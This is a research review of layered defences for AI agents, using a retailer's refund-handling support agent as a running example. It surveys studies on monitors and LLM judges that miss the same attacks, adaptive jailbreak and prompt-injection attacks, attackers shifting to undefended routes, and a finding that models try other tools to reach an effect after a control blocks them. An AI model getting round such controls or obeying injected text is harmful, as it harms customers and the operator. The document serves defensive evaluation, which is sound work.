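In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested the multiplication argument on 1,119 agent actions, including commands that delete data or expose credentials. The labels mark 560 as actions to block, 379 as harmless and 180 as deserving a warning. Five layers assessed each action separately. One was a set of 174 rules that each look for a pattern in the action's text. The other four were LLM judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

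Each layer could allow an action, warn about it, block it or ask a person to review it. Yang counted a miss if a layer allowed a harmful action or only warned about it. Yang counted requests for review as catches in the primary count, but as misses in the strict count because the layer itself hadn't stopped the action.

On the primary count, the rules missed 13.4% of the 560 harmful actions, and Opus and Haiku each missed 10.5%. If misses were independent, the rules and Opus would both miss about 8 of the same actions, and Haiku and Opus would both miss about 6. The rules and Opus both missed 7, but Haiku and Opus both missed 29, nearly half of each judge's misses. By the formula above, the correlation was about −0.02 for the rules and Opus and 0.43 for the two judges.

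All the rule-and-judge pairs had correlations near zero, but the data were too sparse to show that they were independent. Yang set limits in advance for how close to independence the pairs had to be, and the data didn't show that any pair met the main limit. Seven joint misses are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction.

The test also didn't include an adaptive attacker, one who changes the attack in response to the defences. An attacker who knows the rules can choose an action that matches none of them and then try to persuade the judge, so the 1.3% joint miss rate doesn't measure the risk from adaptive attackers.

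### Counting multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang converts a joint miss rate into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent, equally good layers that would produce the same joint miss rate:

Equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here, g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For two layers, it is the square root of the product of the two rates. The formula works because n independent layers that each miss a share g of attacks would jointly miss gⁿ, and taking logarithms gives n.

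For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or about 0.119, and the joint miss rate is 7/560, or 0.0125. Dividing the natural log of the joint miss rate by that of g gives −4.38 / −2.13, or about 2.1 layers. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 29/560, or 0.052, which gives −2.96 / −2.25, or about 1.3 layers, so the second judge added about a third of an independent layer.

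The lowest possible score, called the floor, occurs when two layers overlap completely, meaning the better one misses nothing that the other catches. The joint miss rate then equals the better layer's miss rate. The floor is 1 if both layers miss the same share of attacks, and it rises as their miss rates move apart because g then lies further above the better layer's rate.

A bad layer can therefore get a good score. Yang tested a blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of harmful actions. Paired with a judge that misses 10%, the blocklist would score about 1.87 even if it caught nothing that the judge missed. Its actual scores with the four judges were 1.91 to 1.97, close to 2 but barely above the minimum for each pairing.

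| Stack | Joint misses, primary | Equivalent layers (floor), primary | Joint misses, strict | Equivalent layers (floor), strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 1.32 (1.00) | 35 | 1.32 (1.05) |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 6 | 1.40 (1.31) | 27 | 1.34 (1.02) |
| Three Claude judges | 26 | 1.47 (1.08) | 32 | 1.46 (1.13) |
| All four judges | 5 | 1.79 (1.61) | 19 | 1.65 (1.13) |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.06 (1.06) | 7 | 2.09 (1.06) |
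| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.25 (1.69) | 2 | 2.77 (1.14) |

A stack can have a lower number of equivalent layers than another and still let fewer attacks through. On the primary count, GPT-5.5 and Opus jointly missed 6 actions and the rules and Opus jointly missed 7, but GPT-5.5 and Opus had a far lower number of equivalent layers. GPT-5.5 missed only 8 actions by itself, and Opus also missed 6 of them. A retailer choosing between two finished stacks should compare their joint misses and use the number of equivalent layers to see whether one layer mostly repeats another's work.

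The rule layer and all 1,119 actions came from Yang's own project, which had tuned the rules on one of the three sets of actions and patched them after testing on a second. The rules missed about 6% of the harmful actions in each of those two sets. They missed 53% in the third, which covers areas the rules weren't written for, such as cloud credentials and databases.

The main result was weaker on a set of risky commands from another team. Every layer missed most of the 558 commands that all the judges assessed. The rule-and-judge pairs scored about midway between complete overlap and independence, still much closer to independence than the pairs of judges. A retailer that writes rules for refunds and then lets the agent manage its cloud accounts might see a similar drop in independence.

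### What a new layer adds

Buyers usually see how accurate a layer is by itself, which can be misleading if they already have other layers. The three Claude judges jointly missed 32 harmful actions, of which the rules caught 28 and GPT-5.5 caught 13. A buyer who already has those judges would therefore catch more by adding the rules than by adding GPT-5.5, even though the rules missed more harmful actions overall on the strict count (13.9%, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5).

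Making a layer more accurate may not help the stack either. Yang added a pack of cloud security rules, which cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The improved rules caught nothing new that any group of three judges had missed, because the judges had already caught almost all of those actions. The crude 50-pattern blocklist had an 85.7% miss rate but caught a few actions that groups of three judges had missed. A layer's accuracy in isolation is therefore not enough to tell how much it adds to the stack, though one rule pack is too little evidence to conclude that better rules are usually redundant.

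Using judges from different companies made little difference. Pairing a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, with each of the other four gave between 1.26 and 1.34 equivalent layers on the strict count, about the same as pairing two Claude models. Pairing the DeepSeek judge with the rules gave 1.83.

These results cover only rules that search for patterns in text. Yang didn't test checks on whether an order belongs to the customer, or permissions tied to the user's task. Those controls may fail on the same attacks as an LLM judge more or less often than text-pattern rules do.

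The value of a layer can also depend on whether the evaluator counts a request for human review as a catch. GPT-5.5 requested review for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more than any other layer. Its miss rate is 1.4% if those requests count as catches, the lowest of the five layers, and 9.8% if they count as misses. The choice changed five of Yang's conclusions, and each time GPT-5.5 looked better when requests counted as catches. For example, on the primary count, which treats requests as catches, GPT-5.5 added 21 catches to those of the three Claude judges, including eight requests for review, while the rules added 22.

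An escalated action counts as caught only if the gate holds it and a reviewer refuses it, so it is a miss if staff approve everything within two seconds. If reviewers refused 80% of the harmful actions they received, about 9 of the 47 that GPT-5.5 escalated would get through. Adding the 8 it missed outright gives a miss rate of about 3%. The retailer can't calculate this rate from the judge's test results because the share refused depends on its own staff.

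### Attacking an assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put a stack together and attacked it, using an attacker that adapts to each defence. They studied jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a chatbot to answer harmful requests. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, a small open model that is fairly easy to jailbreak. It had seven safeguards:

- two filters that look for unusual text
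- two probes that read the model's internal state
- a guard model that classifies prompts and answers
- an instruction that encourages the model to refuse
- an aggregator that tries several slightly altered copies of each prompt and follows the majority result

The attack combined and rearranged framing sentences around each of 100 harmful requests, keeping the versions that worked best. It succeeded 74% of the time against the unprotected model, 3% with only the guard model in place, and 65% with only the aggregator. The other five safeguards each made no clear difference.

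Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the stack without the guard model because it blocked so much. The table gives the results for the remaining six layers, and for harmless requests to all seven. The first row is calculated by treating the layers as independent. The second row combines the results from testing each layer separately, request by request. An attack counts as getting through only if it beat every layer, and a harmless request counts as refused if any layer led to a refusal.

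| | Harmful requests that succeeded, six layers | Harmless requests refused, seven layers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rates treated as independent | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Separate results combined | 0.473 | 0.60 |
| Assembled stack | 0.573 | 0.83 |
| Layer with the largest effect, used alone | 0.647 | 0.39 |
| Model without safeguards | 0.74 | 0.08 |

The 0.14 is far too low partly because each separate rate already includes the effect of the model's own refusals. If six safeguards did nothing, the attack success rate measured with each would be 0.74. Multiplying those six rates gives 0.16 because it counts the model's refusals six times.

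Combining the results request by request avoids that mistake but still overestimated the protection. It predicted that 47.3% of attacks would beat the six layers, but 57.3% did. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but chance may explain much of it. The attack involves random choices, and two runs against the unprotected model only partly agreed on which requests succeeded (correlation 0.62). Each run succeeded on 74% of requests, but by the formula at the start, only about 67% would succeed in both. If the two runs were treated as two layers, this drop would be mistaken for protection.

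The pair of text filters shows the same pattern. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each filter separately, it blocked none of the finished prompts. Combining the separate results still gave a predicted attack success rate of 0.65, but the actual rate against the assembled pair was 0.72, about the same as with no defence. Whatever the cause, combining separate test results can make a retailer's stack look stronger than it is.

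No pair of layers tested together did better than its stronger layer alone. All six layers together lowered the attack success rate to 0.573, from 0.647 for the best single layer. Adding the guard model lowered it to 0.023, but the rate with the guard model alone was 0.030, and that difference is too small to show that the other six layers helped.

Correlation between layers can be misleading when they block nothing. In another test, every safeguard received the same 800 attack prompts. One text filter and one probe blocked none of them, so their failures were perfectly correlated, but this doesn't show whether the two mechanisms share a weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend running the same prompts against the unprotected model to identify such cases.

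The comparison also shows when a layer is blocking attacks that would have failed anyway. On Llama-2, a model that refuses much more readily, one probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, yet the results were nearly the same as with no defence. If its input filter catches 60% of test emails, the retailer should check how many of those emails would have fooled the agent without the filter.

The advantage of the strongest layer, the guard model, also depended on the type of attack. Only 3% of attacks got past it when the attacker rearranged framing sentences, but 19% did when an AI model rewrote the requests. The second attack tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts, so extra attempts don't explain its success. A retailer that tested only the first attack might wrongly conclude that the guard model made the other layers unnecessary.

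These percentages are not estimates for the support agent. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested harmful answers from two small chat models that used no tools, and they excluded prompt injection. Their stack also had no equivalent of an action gate or a limited credential.

### False alarms add up

An attack has to get past every layer, but a false alarm from any one layer can delay an honest customer. Suppose two filters each wrongly flag 5% of harmless emails. Together they delay 9.75% of those emails if their mistakes are independent, but only 5% if they always flag the same ones. Layers that tend to make the same mistakes therefore stop fewer attacks than independent layers, but also delay fewer customers.

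The combined false-positive rate rises quickly when filters are less accurate. Detectors in *Passing the Test You Trained On* wrongly flagged a fifth of harmless text. Three independent filters with that false-positive rate would together flag 49% of it.

In the tests by Alotaibi and Ahmed, the seven safeguards refused many of the same harmless requests. If their refusals had been independent, at least one safeguard would have refused 81% of the requests, but combining the separate results gave only 60%. The assembled stack refused 83%, which included every request that any safeguard had refused separately and another 23 out of 100 that none had. On a different set of 400 harmless requests, the stack refused 398.

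An interaction between safeguards is a better explanation here than it was for the attacks, because the result was the same in all three runs. Two of the safeguards change the model's input rather than just blocking or allowing it. The instruction makes the model more cautious, and the aggregator gives it garbled copies of the request. Together, they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. The retailer could see the same effect if it added a stern warning to the agent's instructions and put special characters between the words of every email, so it would need to test both changes together on ordinary emails.

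Layers that miss different attacks can still share false alarms. In Yang's study, the rules and the DeepSeek judge showed no detectable correlation in their misses. Each wrongly flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions, and both flagged the same 6, compared with about one expected if their false alarms were independent. All six were commands that resembled data theft or probing. Six cases are too few to establish a general pattern, but they are a reason to measure misses and false alarms separately.

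Changing the model can also trade one kind of error for the other. In the main test, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions and wrongly flagged 4 of the 379 harmless ones. In a repeat with Sonnet 4.6, the judge missed 21 and wrongly flagged 76. The model version wasn't the only cause, because an earlier test, recorded as using Sonnet 4.6 under somewhat different conditions, had 38 misses and 6 false alarms. In all three tests, the judges' misses overlapped much more with each other than with those of the rules. After a model update, a retailer's choice of layers could therefore still make sense even if its miss and false alarm rates have changed substantially.

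### Hard cases and shared blind spots

Two judges may miss the same attack because they share a weakness, perhaps from similar training, or because the attack is hard for any judge to recognise. Neither study can separate these explanations. Yang estimates that difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the judges' extra joint misses, depending on how the analysis measures difficulty and counts escalations. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute 71% of the correlation between safeguards on Vicuna to difficulty by one method and 83% by another, but only 34% on Llama-2.

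The remainder may come from a shared weakness, but it could also come from imperfect measures of difficulty or from how the researchers built and graded the tests. Yang checked one possible shared weakness, disguised commands such as encoded text. These defeated two judges at once less often than ordinary commands did, whereas a shared weakness for disguises would make joint failures more common, though the test included very few joint misses. A more convincing experiment would change only the suspected cause, such as the model behind the safeguards.

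What the retailer should buy depends on why its two judges miss the same attacks. If they share a weakness, a different kind of judge may catch what they miss. If some refund requests are hard to assess from their text, another judge reading that text will probably struggle too. The retailer would then gain more by giving a layer new information. For example, a customer's claim that a parcel never arrived reads the same whether or not it is true, but the courier's delivery record may settle it.

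## What tests of incomplete stacks have found

The retailer can test whether a courier's record or a second judge adds more to its stack. It could collect 100 attack emails, send them to the support agent with every layer switched on, and count how many succeed. It would then switch one layer off, resend the emails and compare the counts. This test, called an ablation, measures what the removed layer contributed.

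How much a layer appears to contribute depends on which other layers are on. Suppose an input filter and a rule in the refund system each stop the same 90 attacks. If either one is switched off, the other still stops all 90, so each appears to contribute nothing. Testing each one alone credits each with 90. Adding them one at a time credits the first with 90 and the second with none. Researchers use all three methods, so a figure for a layer's contribution means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

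### Adding layers one at a time

Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, added three layers in turn to systems that answer questions from retrieved documents: a content filter, guardrails and response verification. They assumed an attacker could plant text among the documents, and ran 847 fixed attacks against seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both from 2023. The content filter compares each retrieved passage with examples of attacks and harmless text. The guardrails are instructions and markers that tell the model to treat the passages as data. Response verification checks the answer before the user sees it, partly with a smaller model trained to spot hijacked answers.

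| Layers in place | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless passages wrongly flagged | Normal performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Filter | 41.0% | 8.2% | 97.1% |
| Filter and guardrails | 23.4% | 6.4% | 95.8% |
| All three | 8.7% | 5.7% | 94.3% |

A team that stopped after adding the filter would still let through about four in ten attacks, mostly the more sophisticated ones. The filter cut the success of simple attacks, such as a plain order to ignore earlier instructions, by 78%, but cut the success of the most sophisticated ones by only 42%. It would therefore usually stop someone who copied an attack from the internet, but a fraudster who wrote one carefully would have much better odds.

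The measured effect of the guardrails depends heavily on the method. Ramakrishnan and Balaji credit them with cutting two kinds of attack by 62% to 67%, but adding them to the filter cut those attacks by only 50% and 43%. The larger figures may come from testing the guardrails without the filter, though the paper doesn't state this. A buyer who already had the filter would need the smaller figures.

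False alarms fell as the stack grew, although they usually add up when any layer can block a message. In this stack, the filter only flags a passage for further checking, and the last layer can clear it after checking the answer. The filter added about 23 milliseconds to each retrieval and verification about 45 to each answer, roughly 2% of the time GPT-4 took to respond. Speed is therefore a poor reason to leave these layers out. Ramakrishnan and Balaji used fixed attacks and acknowledge that attackers could adapt to the defences.

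### Defences that each cover one route

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested each defence alone as well as the whole stack, which makes the gaps in a partial stack easier to find. Their system has six agents that analyse company filings, with an orchestrator that assigns the work. Paul and Nandy ran 14 types of attack, with 50 versions of each, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest success rate among the three models. An attack counted as successful if it got an agent to act outside its permitted role.

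Message signing attaches a cryptographic signature and a record of origin to every message between agents. Sanitisation checks the format, length and content of everything that enters or leaves an agent. Role-based access gives each agent only the tools its job requires. Anomaly detection looks for messages that don't fit the expected flow of work. The averages in the table weight each route by its number of attack types.

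| Defence added to basic instructions | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Sanitisation | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Role-based access | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

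Paul and Nandy give the final success rate as 4.2%, not 3.2%, and don't explain the difference. Either figure is a large improvement on 31.2%. But message signing doesn't stop attacks that come through a poisoned document, because the agent that reads the document then validly signs its own tainted message. A company that adopted only signing would protect messages between its agents well but would have no defence where most outside text comes in.

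With role-based access, no attack in the tests got an agent to use a tool outside its role, although this defence had the weakest average result. That average treats a corrupted answer and an unauthorised payment as equal failures. A retailer mainly concerned about unauthorised payments could reasonably choose role-based access first, even though sanitisation stops more attacks overall.

The full stack stopped more attacks on three of the four routes than would be expected if its defences worked independently. For user input, multiplying the effects of the separate defences gives an attack success rate of about 6.2%, but the reported rate was 3.8%. Layers more often fail on the same attacks, which would make the rate higher than 6.2%, so another team needs to repeat this result before anyone relies on it. The stack added 225 milliseconds (4.7%) to a 4.8-second job, and the sanitisation classifier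 wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages.

### Finding the layer that stopped an attack

An attack success rate doesn't show what stopped the failed attacks. If 73% of attacks fail because the model refuses them, the retailer's action gate may never have been tested. For *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Han (2026) recorded the traffic between three agent programs and the five models behind them to find where each attack stopped. In 900 runs, another agent sent a task designed to get decoy files stolen.

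| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused or did only the harmless part | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model began the harmful part, then stopped | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model carried it out, but the agent program blocked it | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 243 | 27.0% |

The model went along with the harmful task in 325 runs, and the agent programs' own controls blocked only 82 of them, about a quarter. Counting the model's refusals as blocks would have made the controls look much more effective. But with one pairing of program and model, the controls blocked one type of attack in all 20 runs, even though the model went along with it every time.

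Attacks succeeded in 12% of runs with Hermes, 24% with OpenClaw and 45% with Claude Code. The difference may come from how each program labeled incoming messages. In the recorded traffic, Hermes warned the model that the sender was untrusted, OpenClaw noted only that the message came from another agent, and Claude Code added no label.

Han tested this explanation by replacing the warning with neutral wording. One type of attack on Hermes then succeeded in 60% of runs, compared with none of the 20 runs with the warning in place. In a separate test, adding a warning to the descriptions of outside tools cut the attack success rate from 95% to zero. With only 20 runs, a measured 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 78%, and zero successes with a true rate as high as 16%. Han also chose the model and attack for which Hermes differed most from the other programs, so the effect elsewhere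 is probably smaller.

In a follow-up, *The Envelope Layer*, Han (2026) ran 1,200 tests with strong and weak labels and with true and forged senders. With strong labels, the share of runs in which the model at least partly complied fell by 56 to 61 percentage points. Weak labels produced about a quarter to a half of that reduction. Strong labels helped less when the attacker made the message appear to come from the agent's own user. The agent's stored memories had more influence than any label, and a memory of a similar task that had gone well made the model more likely to comply. Labels are easy to add and worth using, but the model can still ignore them.

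### An output filter with a perfect score

The best result for a single layer comes from *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put three secrets, including an access token, in the instructions of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An automated attacker sent it ten messages per round, scored the replies and built on its best attempts in the next round. The researchers tested nine configurations, from no defence to every defence at once.

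Each defence that relied on the model's obedience failed within 277 rounds, and so did an input filter. The output filter, a piece of ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the chatbot's instructions, let through no recorded leak in three runs of 5,000 attacks. Three runs with every defence switched on had the same result. (The paper gives a total of 15,000 attacks for all six runs, but six runs of 5,000 make 30,000, so the figure probably refers to each configuration.)

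This success depended on the secrets being known strings and on how the researchers counted leaks. The filter searched each reply for exact text from the instructions, and the scoring searched for the same kind of text, so a reply that reworded or encoded a secret could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a check that looks at meaning. The absence of recorded leaks is good evidence that no attacker can use a prompt to disable a text search, but weak evidence that no secret got out.

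The retailer could use such a filter to block an access key, which the agent never has a reason to email. Keeping the key out of the model's instructions would be better, as Deep and colleagues also recommend. The filter is much less useful for a customer's address, because the agent may need to send the address to that customer, and a list of forbidden strings can't identify the right recipient. The filter also doesn't prevent a false refund, which requires no secret text in the reply.

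Deep and colleagues then removed the output filter from the full stack, and 23 of 5,000 attacks produced a leak. The worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale where one complete secret scores 0.30, so the leaks contained the chatbot's name or fragments of its instructions but no complete secret. The filter's measured effect depended on the other defences in place. As the only defence, it reduced full disclosure to no recorded leaks, but in the full stack it prevented only these 23 minor leaks.

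Each of the remaining layers eventually leaked its secrets when used alone, but together they went 500 rounds without leaking any secret verbatim. This supports combining weak layers, although it rests on one run and the same text-matching score. Deep and colleagues give no figures for added delay, and several of them work for a company that sells this kind of testing.

### What "switched off" means

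An ablation can also mislead when other layers pass cases to the layer being removed. Suppose the retailer's refund rules approve clear cases, refuse others and send the doubtful ones to an LLM judge. If a tester switches off the judge, the payment system still has to pay the doubtful refunds, refuse them or hold them for staff, and the judge's measured contribution depends on which it does.

In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) measured how large the difference can be, using BARBICAN, a gateway their research group built to check for prompt injection before tool calls go ahead. Its early stages settle the clear cases and send borderline prompts to a classifier called the arbitrator. In a test with 25,000 prompts, half of them malicious, 7,453 reached the arbitrator. They then switched the arbitrator off in three ways.

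| Treatment of borderline prompts with the arbitrator off | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Treated as allowed, subject to later checks | 674 |
| Left unresolved, which usually means blocked | 135 |
| Treated as malicious, the gateway's own fallback | 12 |

The arbitrator's apparent contribution varies 56-fold, although the arbitrator itself did not change. Most of the 674 comes from moving the borderline prompts out of a category that the gateway blocks by default.

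Substitution avoids this problem by leaving the stage in place and replacing its verdicts with a constant answer. Making the arbitrator always answer "malicious" changed 12 decisions, all for the better, while making it always answer "harmless" changed 140, all for the worse. The real arbitrator was therefore slightly worse than a rule that blocked everything sent to the arbitrator.

These two runs also show the most that any arbitrator could achieve. The arbitrator's verdict matters only for borderline prompts that the gateway would release if they were called harmless, because the gateway blocks all the others regardless. Compared with blocking everything, a better arbitrator can add at most as many correct decisions as there are harmless prompts in this group. In BARBICAN, the group contained 152 prompts, all of them attacks, so even a perfect arbitrator could not have beaten the constant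 answer.

The arbitrator had a fault that made it worse than chance at separating attacks from harmless prompts. After the researchers repaired the fault, the arbitrator separated them fairly well, yet the gateway caught slightly fewer attacks. Putting a much stronger classifier in the arbitrator's place changed 16 decisions, while putting that classifier in an earlier stage changed 1,015. A retailer could similarly waste money on a better judge if most of the judge's decisions have no effect under its refund rules.

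Ordinary ablation is sometimes reliable. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also simulated a stack of public classifiers in which about half of the borderline prompts were attacks and the final stage could release many harmless ones. Switching that stage off and substituting its answers had effects of similar size, and the stage was clearly worth keeping. Ordinary ablation becomes unreliable when earlier layers pass on almost only attacks, or when later rules overrule the stage.

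They also examined evaluations of 19 layered defences, including the one by Ramakrishnan and Balaji, and found that 16 measured the contributions of parts by removing or isolating them. Only one fully explained what happened to the inputs of a missing stage, and none reported what share of those inputs were attacks. The 56-fold range comes from testing prompts on a single system, not completed agent actions, so it doesn't show the typical error. But without the missing details, it is hard to know how far to trust the published contributions of layers that handle only borderline cases.

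### Short tests and adaptive attackers

A stack can also look strong because the test ended too soon. Deep and colleagues first ran each defence for 25 rounds, or 250 attacks. One defence, which repeats the security rules before and after the user's message, leaked in 0.4% of cases with a worst score of 0.05. When the test continued to round 277, the leak rate rose to 3.8% and the worst score to 0.95. The defences that failed generally held for a long time and then broke suddenly.

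Chance alone can hide a weakness in a short test. If each attack independently had a 0.46% chance of success (23 in 5,000), a test of 250 attacks would find no successes about a third of the time. A short test is even more likely to miss a weakness when the attacker learns, because later attacks are more dangerous. Deep and colleagues warn against tests of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds, but two of their own defences lasted 247 and 277 rounds, so even 100 would have been too few.

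*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers. The defences ranged from special prompts to additional training, and most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers chose automated attack methods for each defence and also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Against most of the defences, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. These defences included Spotlighting, the text-marking technique that Microsoft uses. Fixed attacks against this kind of text marking had succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

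Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort breaking it would take. A fraudster after a 30-pound refund may give up long before using that much computing power. They also tested each defence alone, so their results don't show that a whole stack would fail as often. But Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests of assembled safeguards give little reason to expect that adding weak layers will always prevent such failures.

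Later studies support the general result. Every model-based defence that Deep and colleagues tested on its own in 2026 failed against their adaptive attacker. Paul and Nandy reported an attack success rate of 4.2%, but they used fixed attacks, so the figure is best read as the success rate of attackers who don't know the stack exists. They cite a review by Maloyan and Namiot in which adaptive attackers succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences.

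### Attacks move to the open route

Displacement occurs when an attacker switches from a route that a control covers to one that it doesn't. In the tests by Paul and Nandy, message signing lowered the average attack success rate from 31.2% to 21.0%. But an attacker who could choose a route would attack through tool outputs, where the success rate was 43% with or without signing. Sanitisation would lead the same attacker to use messages between agents, where the rate was 31%. Only the full stack lowered the success rate on the attacker's best remaining route to below 5%.

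The routes available depend on the attacker. A stranger with only an email address can't normally write to the channel between the retailer's agents, so signing that channel matters less against them than checking incoming email. An attacker who has taken over a supplier's agent may be able to use both routes. The average across routes is useful only if attackers use them in roughly the proportions the researchers chose, and adaptive attackers have no reason to do so.

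Displacement can happen without any new effort by the attacker. Han found that after an agent program blocked a harmful action, the model often tried to achieve the same effect in another way, because it was still trying to complete the task it had accepted. A control therefore works only if it covers every tool that can produce the same effect. For the support agent, a ban on gift-card refunds should also cover store credit, replacement orders and discount codes, since a hijacked agent may offer any of them after the refund is blocked.

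### Several weak layers or one strong design

Most of the defences above try to recognise an attack or persuade the model to resist it. An architectural control limits what an attack can change, even if nothing recognises it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a well-known example. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how it splits the agent into a planner and an executor. The planner sets out the steps using only the trusted request. The executor handles outside data, which can't alter the plan. DRIFT, ACE and PFI use a similar separation.

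Suppose an employee asks such an agent to check the courier's record for order 5512, refund the customer if the parcel is lost, and send a confirmation. The planner fixes those steps before the agent opens any outside material, so a malicious note in the courier's record can't add a step that sends out another customer's account details. This holds however persuasive the note is, so an adaptive attacker can't add a step by rewriting it.

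Separating the plan from the data protects the agent's choice of actions better than it protects the facts behind them. The note could still falsely state that the parcel is lost, and the agent would then follow its plan correctly and pay a refund that isn't owed. The note could also supply a wrong account number for a step that needs one.

The separation also makes some tasks difficult. A customer might email, "Refund one lamp and send the other to my new address." The right actions depend on the email, which the planner must not read. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks, and by their count 34 of 41 published defences can't handle them. The retailer could write fixed plans for common requests, such as questions about parcels, and pass unusual emails to staff. That would keep most of the security but lose some of the benefit of using an agent.

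Common benchmarks don't measure this loss. Wang and colleagues reviewed five, including AgentDojo, which tests agents that use tools, and found that none contained context-dependent tasks. A defence that makes the agent ignore everything except the user's request can score well on such a benchmark because the request already contains all the necessary instructions. High usefulness scores may therefore be a poor guide to performance at a support desk, where much of the work begins with a stranger's email.

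Wang and colleagues built a benchmark with such tasks, AgentPI, and tested eight defences on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They did not test CaMeL, so the results don't measure its drawbacks. Two controls on the agent's actions, Progent and Melon, stopped nearly all attacks that switched the agent to an unauthorised tool or abused a user's permission to follow a document's instructions. Defences generally failed when the attack corrupted information that the task legitimately needed, such as a value or a condition. Some of the controls on actions required up to three times the normal amount of computation, and some refused so early that the agent became useless for complex tasks.

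None of these studies tested a CaMeL-type design and a layered stack against the same adaptive attacker on the same tasks, so their percentages can't show which is better. The case for the architectural control is good, but it rests mainly on how the controls work. A filter has to recognise each new wording of an attack, while a fixed plan or a narrow credential rules out a whole class of actions. The tests of action gates by Aljumaily and colleagues also support this argument.

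The retailer can get some of this benefit without rebuilding its agent. A refund limit in the payment system and a credential that opens only one customer's account both hold however the model plans its work. The agent can still read the email and decide what to do within those limits. Weaker layers are then most useful for harms that such rules can't express, like a false statement in a reply.

### Which partial stacks have held up

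Incomplete stacks have done best when they protected one narrow asset and covered the tested routes to it. Each result in the table applies to a particular asset and attacker, so a good result in one row doesn't imply a good result in another.

| Partial stack | Asset | Attacker | Result | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-text output filter | Secrets stored as fixed text | Adaptive program; 15,000 attacks | No recorded leaks | Reworded or encoded secrets; harmful actions |
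| Several input and prompt defences | The same secrets | Adaptive program; 5,000 attacks | No whole secret leaked verbatim | The same gaps, plus minor leaks |
| Any one of those defences | The same secrets | Adaptive program; up to 2,770 attacks | All failed | The secrets themselves |
| Content filter alone | Answers based on documents | Fixed attacks | 41.0% succeeded | Sophisticated attacks above all |
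| Message signing | Messages between agents | Fixed attacks | 2.8% succeeded on that route | User input and tool outputs |
| Role-based access | Tools outside an agent's role | Fixed attacks | No unauthorised use | Misuse of permitted tools |
| Strong warning label in Hermes | Files the agent can reach | One type of attack, 20 runs | None succeeded | Forged senders; misleading memories |
| Progent or Melon | The agent's choice of tool | Attacks built for AgentPI | Almost none succeeded | Corrupted values and conditions |

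Of the tests in the table, only those by Deep and colleagues used an attacker that adapts to the defences, and they counted only exact matches with text in the chatbot's instructions. The evidence on protecting the support agent's main assets, money and customer records, comes mostly from fixed attacks and from reasoning about what each control makes impossible. The retailer can get some of the missing evidence by giving its testers a full description of the stack and several weeks to try to get one gift-card refund paid by any route.

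## What organisations deploy and what incidents show

Companies rarely publish details of their agent security controls, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from surveys. Security vendors fund many of these surveys and often sell the control that respondents turn out to lack, so the samples and exact questions matter as much as the percentages.

### Where the 47% figure comes from

According to Microsoft's February 2026 report *Cyber Pulse*, 47% of organisations are implementing specific security controls for generative AI, and over 80% of Fortune 500 companies use active agents. These figures don't show how many Fortune 500 companies have the controls to manage their agents, because the 47% covers organisations generally and isn't specific to agent controls. TechTarget's *AI agents are running wild* nevertheless combines the figures and concludes that less than half of these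 companies have such controls.

The 47% comes from a survey in Microsoft's *Unifying Data Protection and AI Innovation* (2026). In July and August 2025, the research company Hypothesis Group questioned 1,725 data security leaders at organisations with at least 500 employees. The question was about employees' use of generative AI. The most common priorities were keeping sensitive data out of AI tools (42%) and training staff to use them securely (38%). A retailer could be part of the 47% because it stops staff from pasting customer records into a chatbot, even if its AI support agent pays refunds with no action gate.

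The 80% figure comes from Microsoft's own usage records and covers agents that customers built with two Microsoft products. An agent counts as active if it had a conversation or ran on its own at least once in 28 days, so a large company could be counted because of a single small trial.

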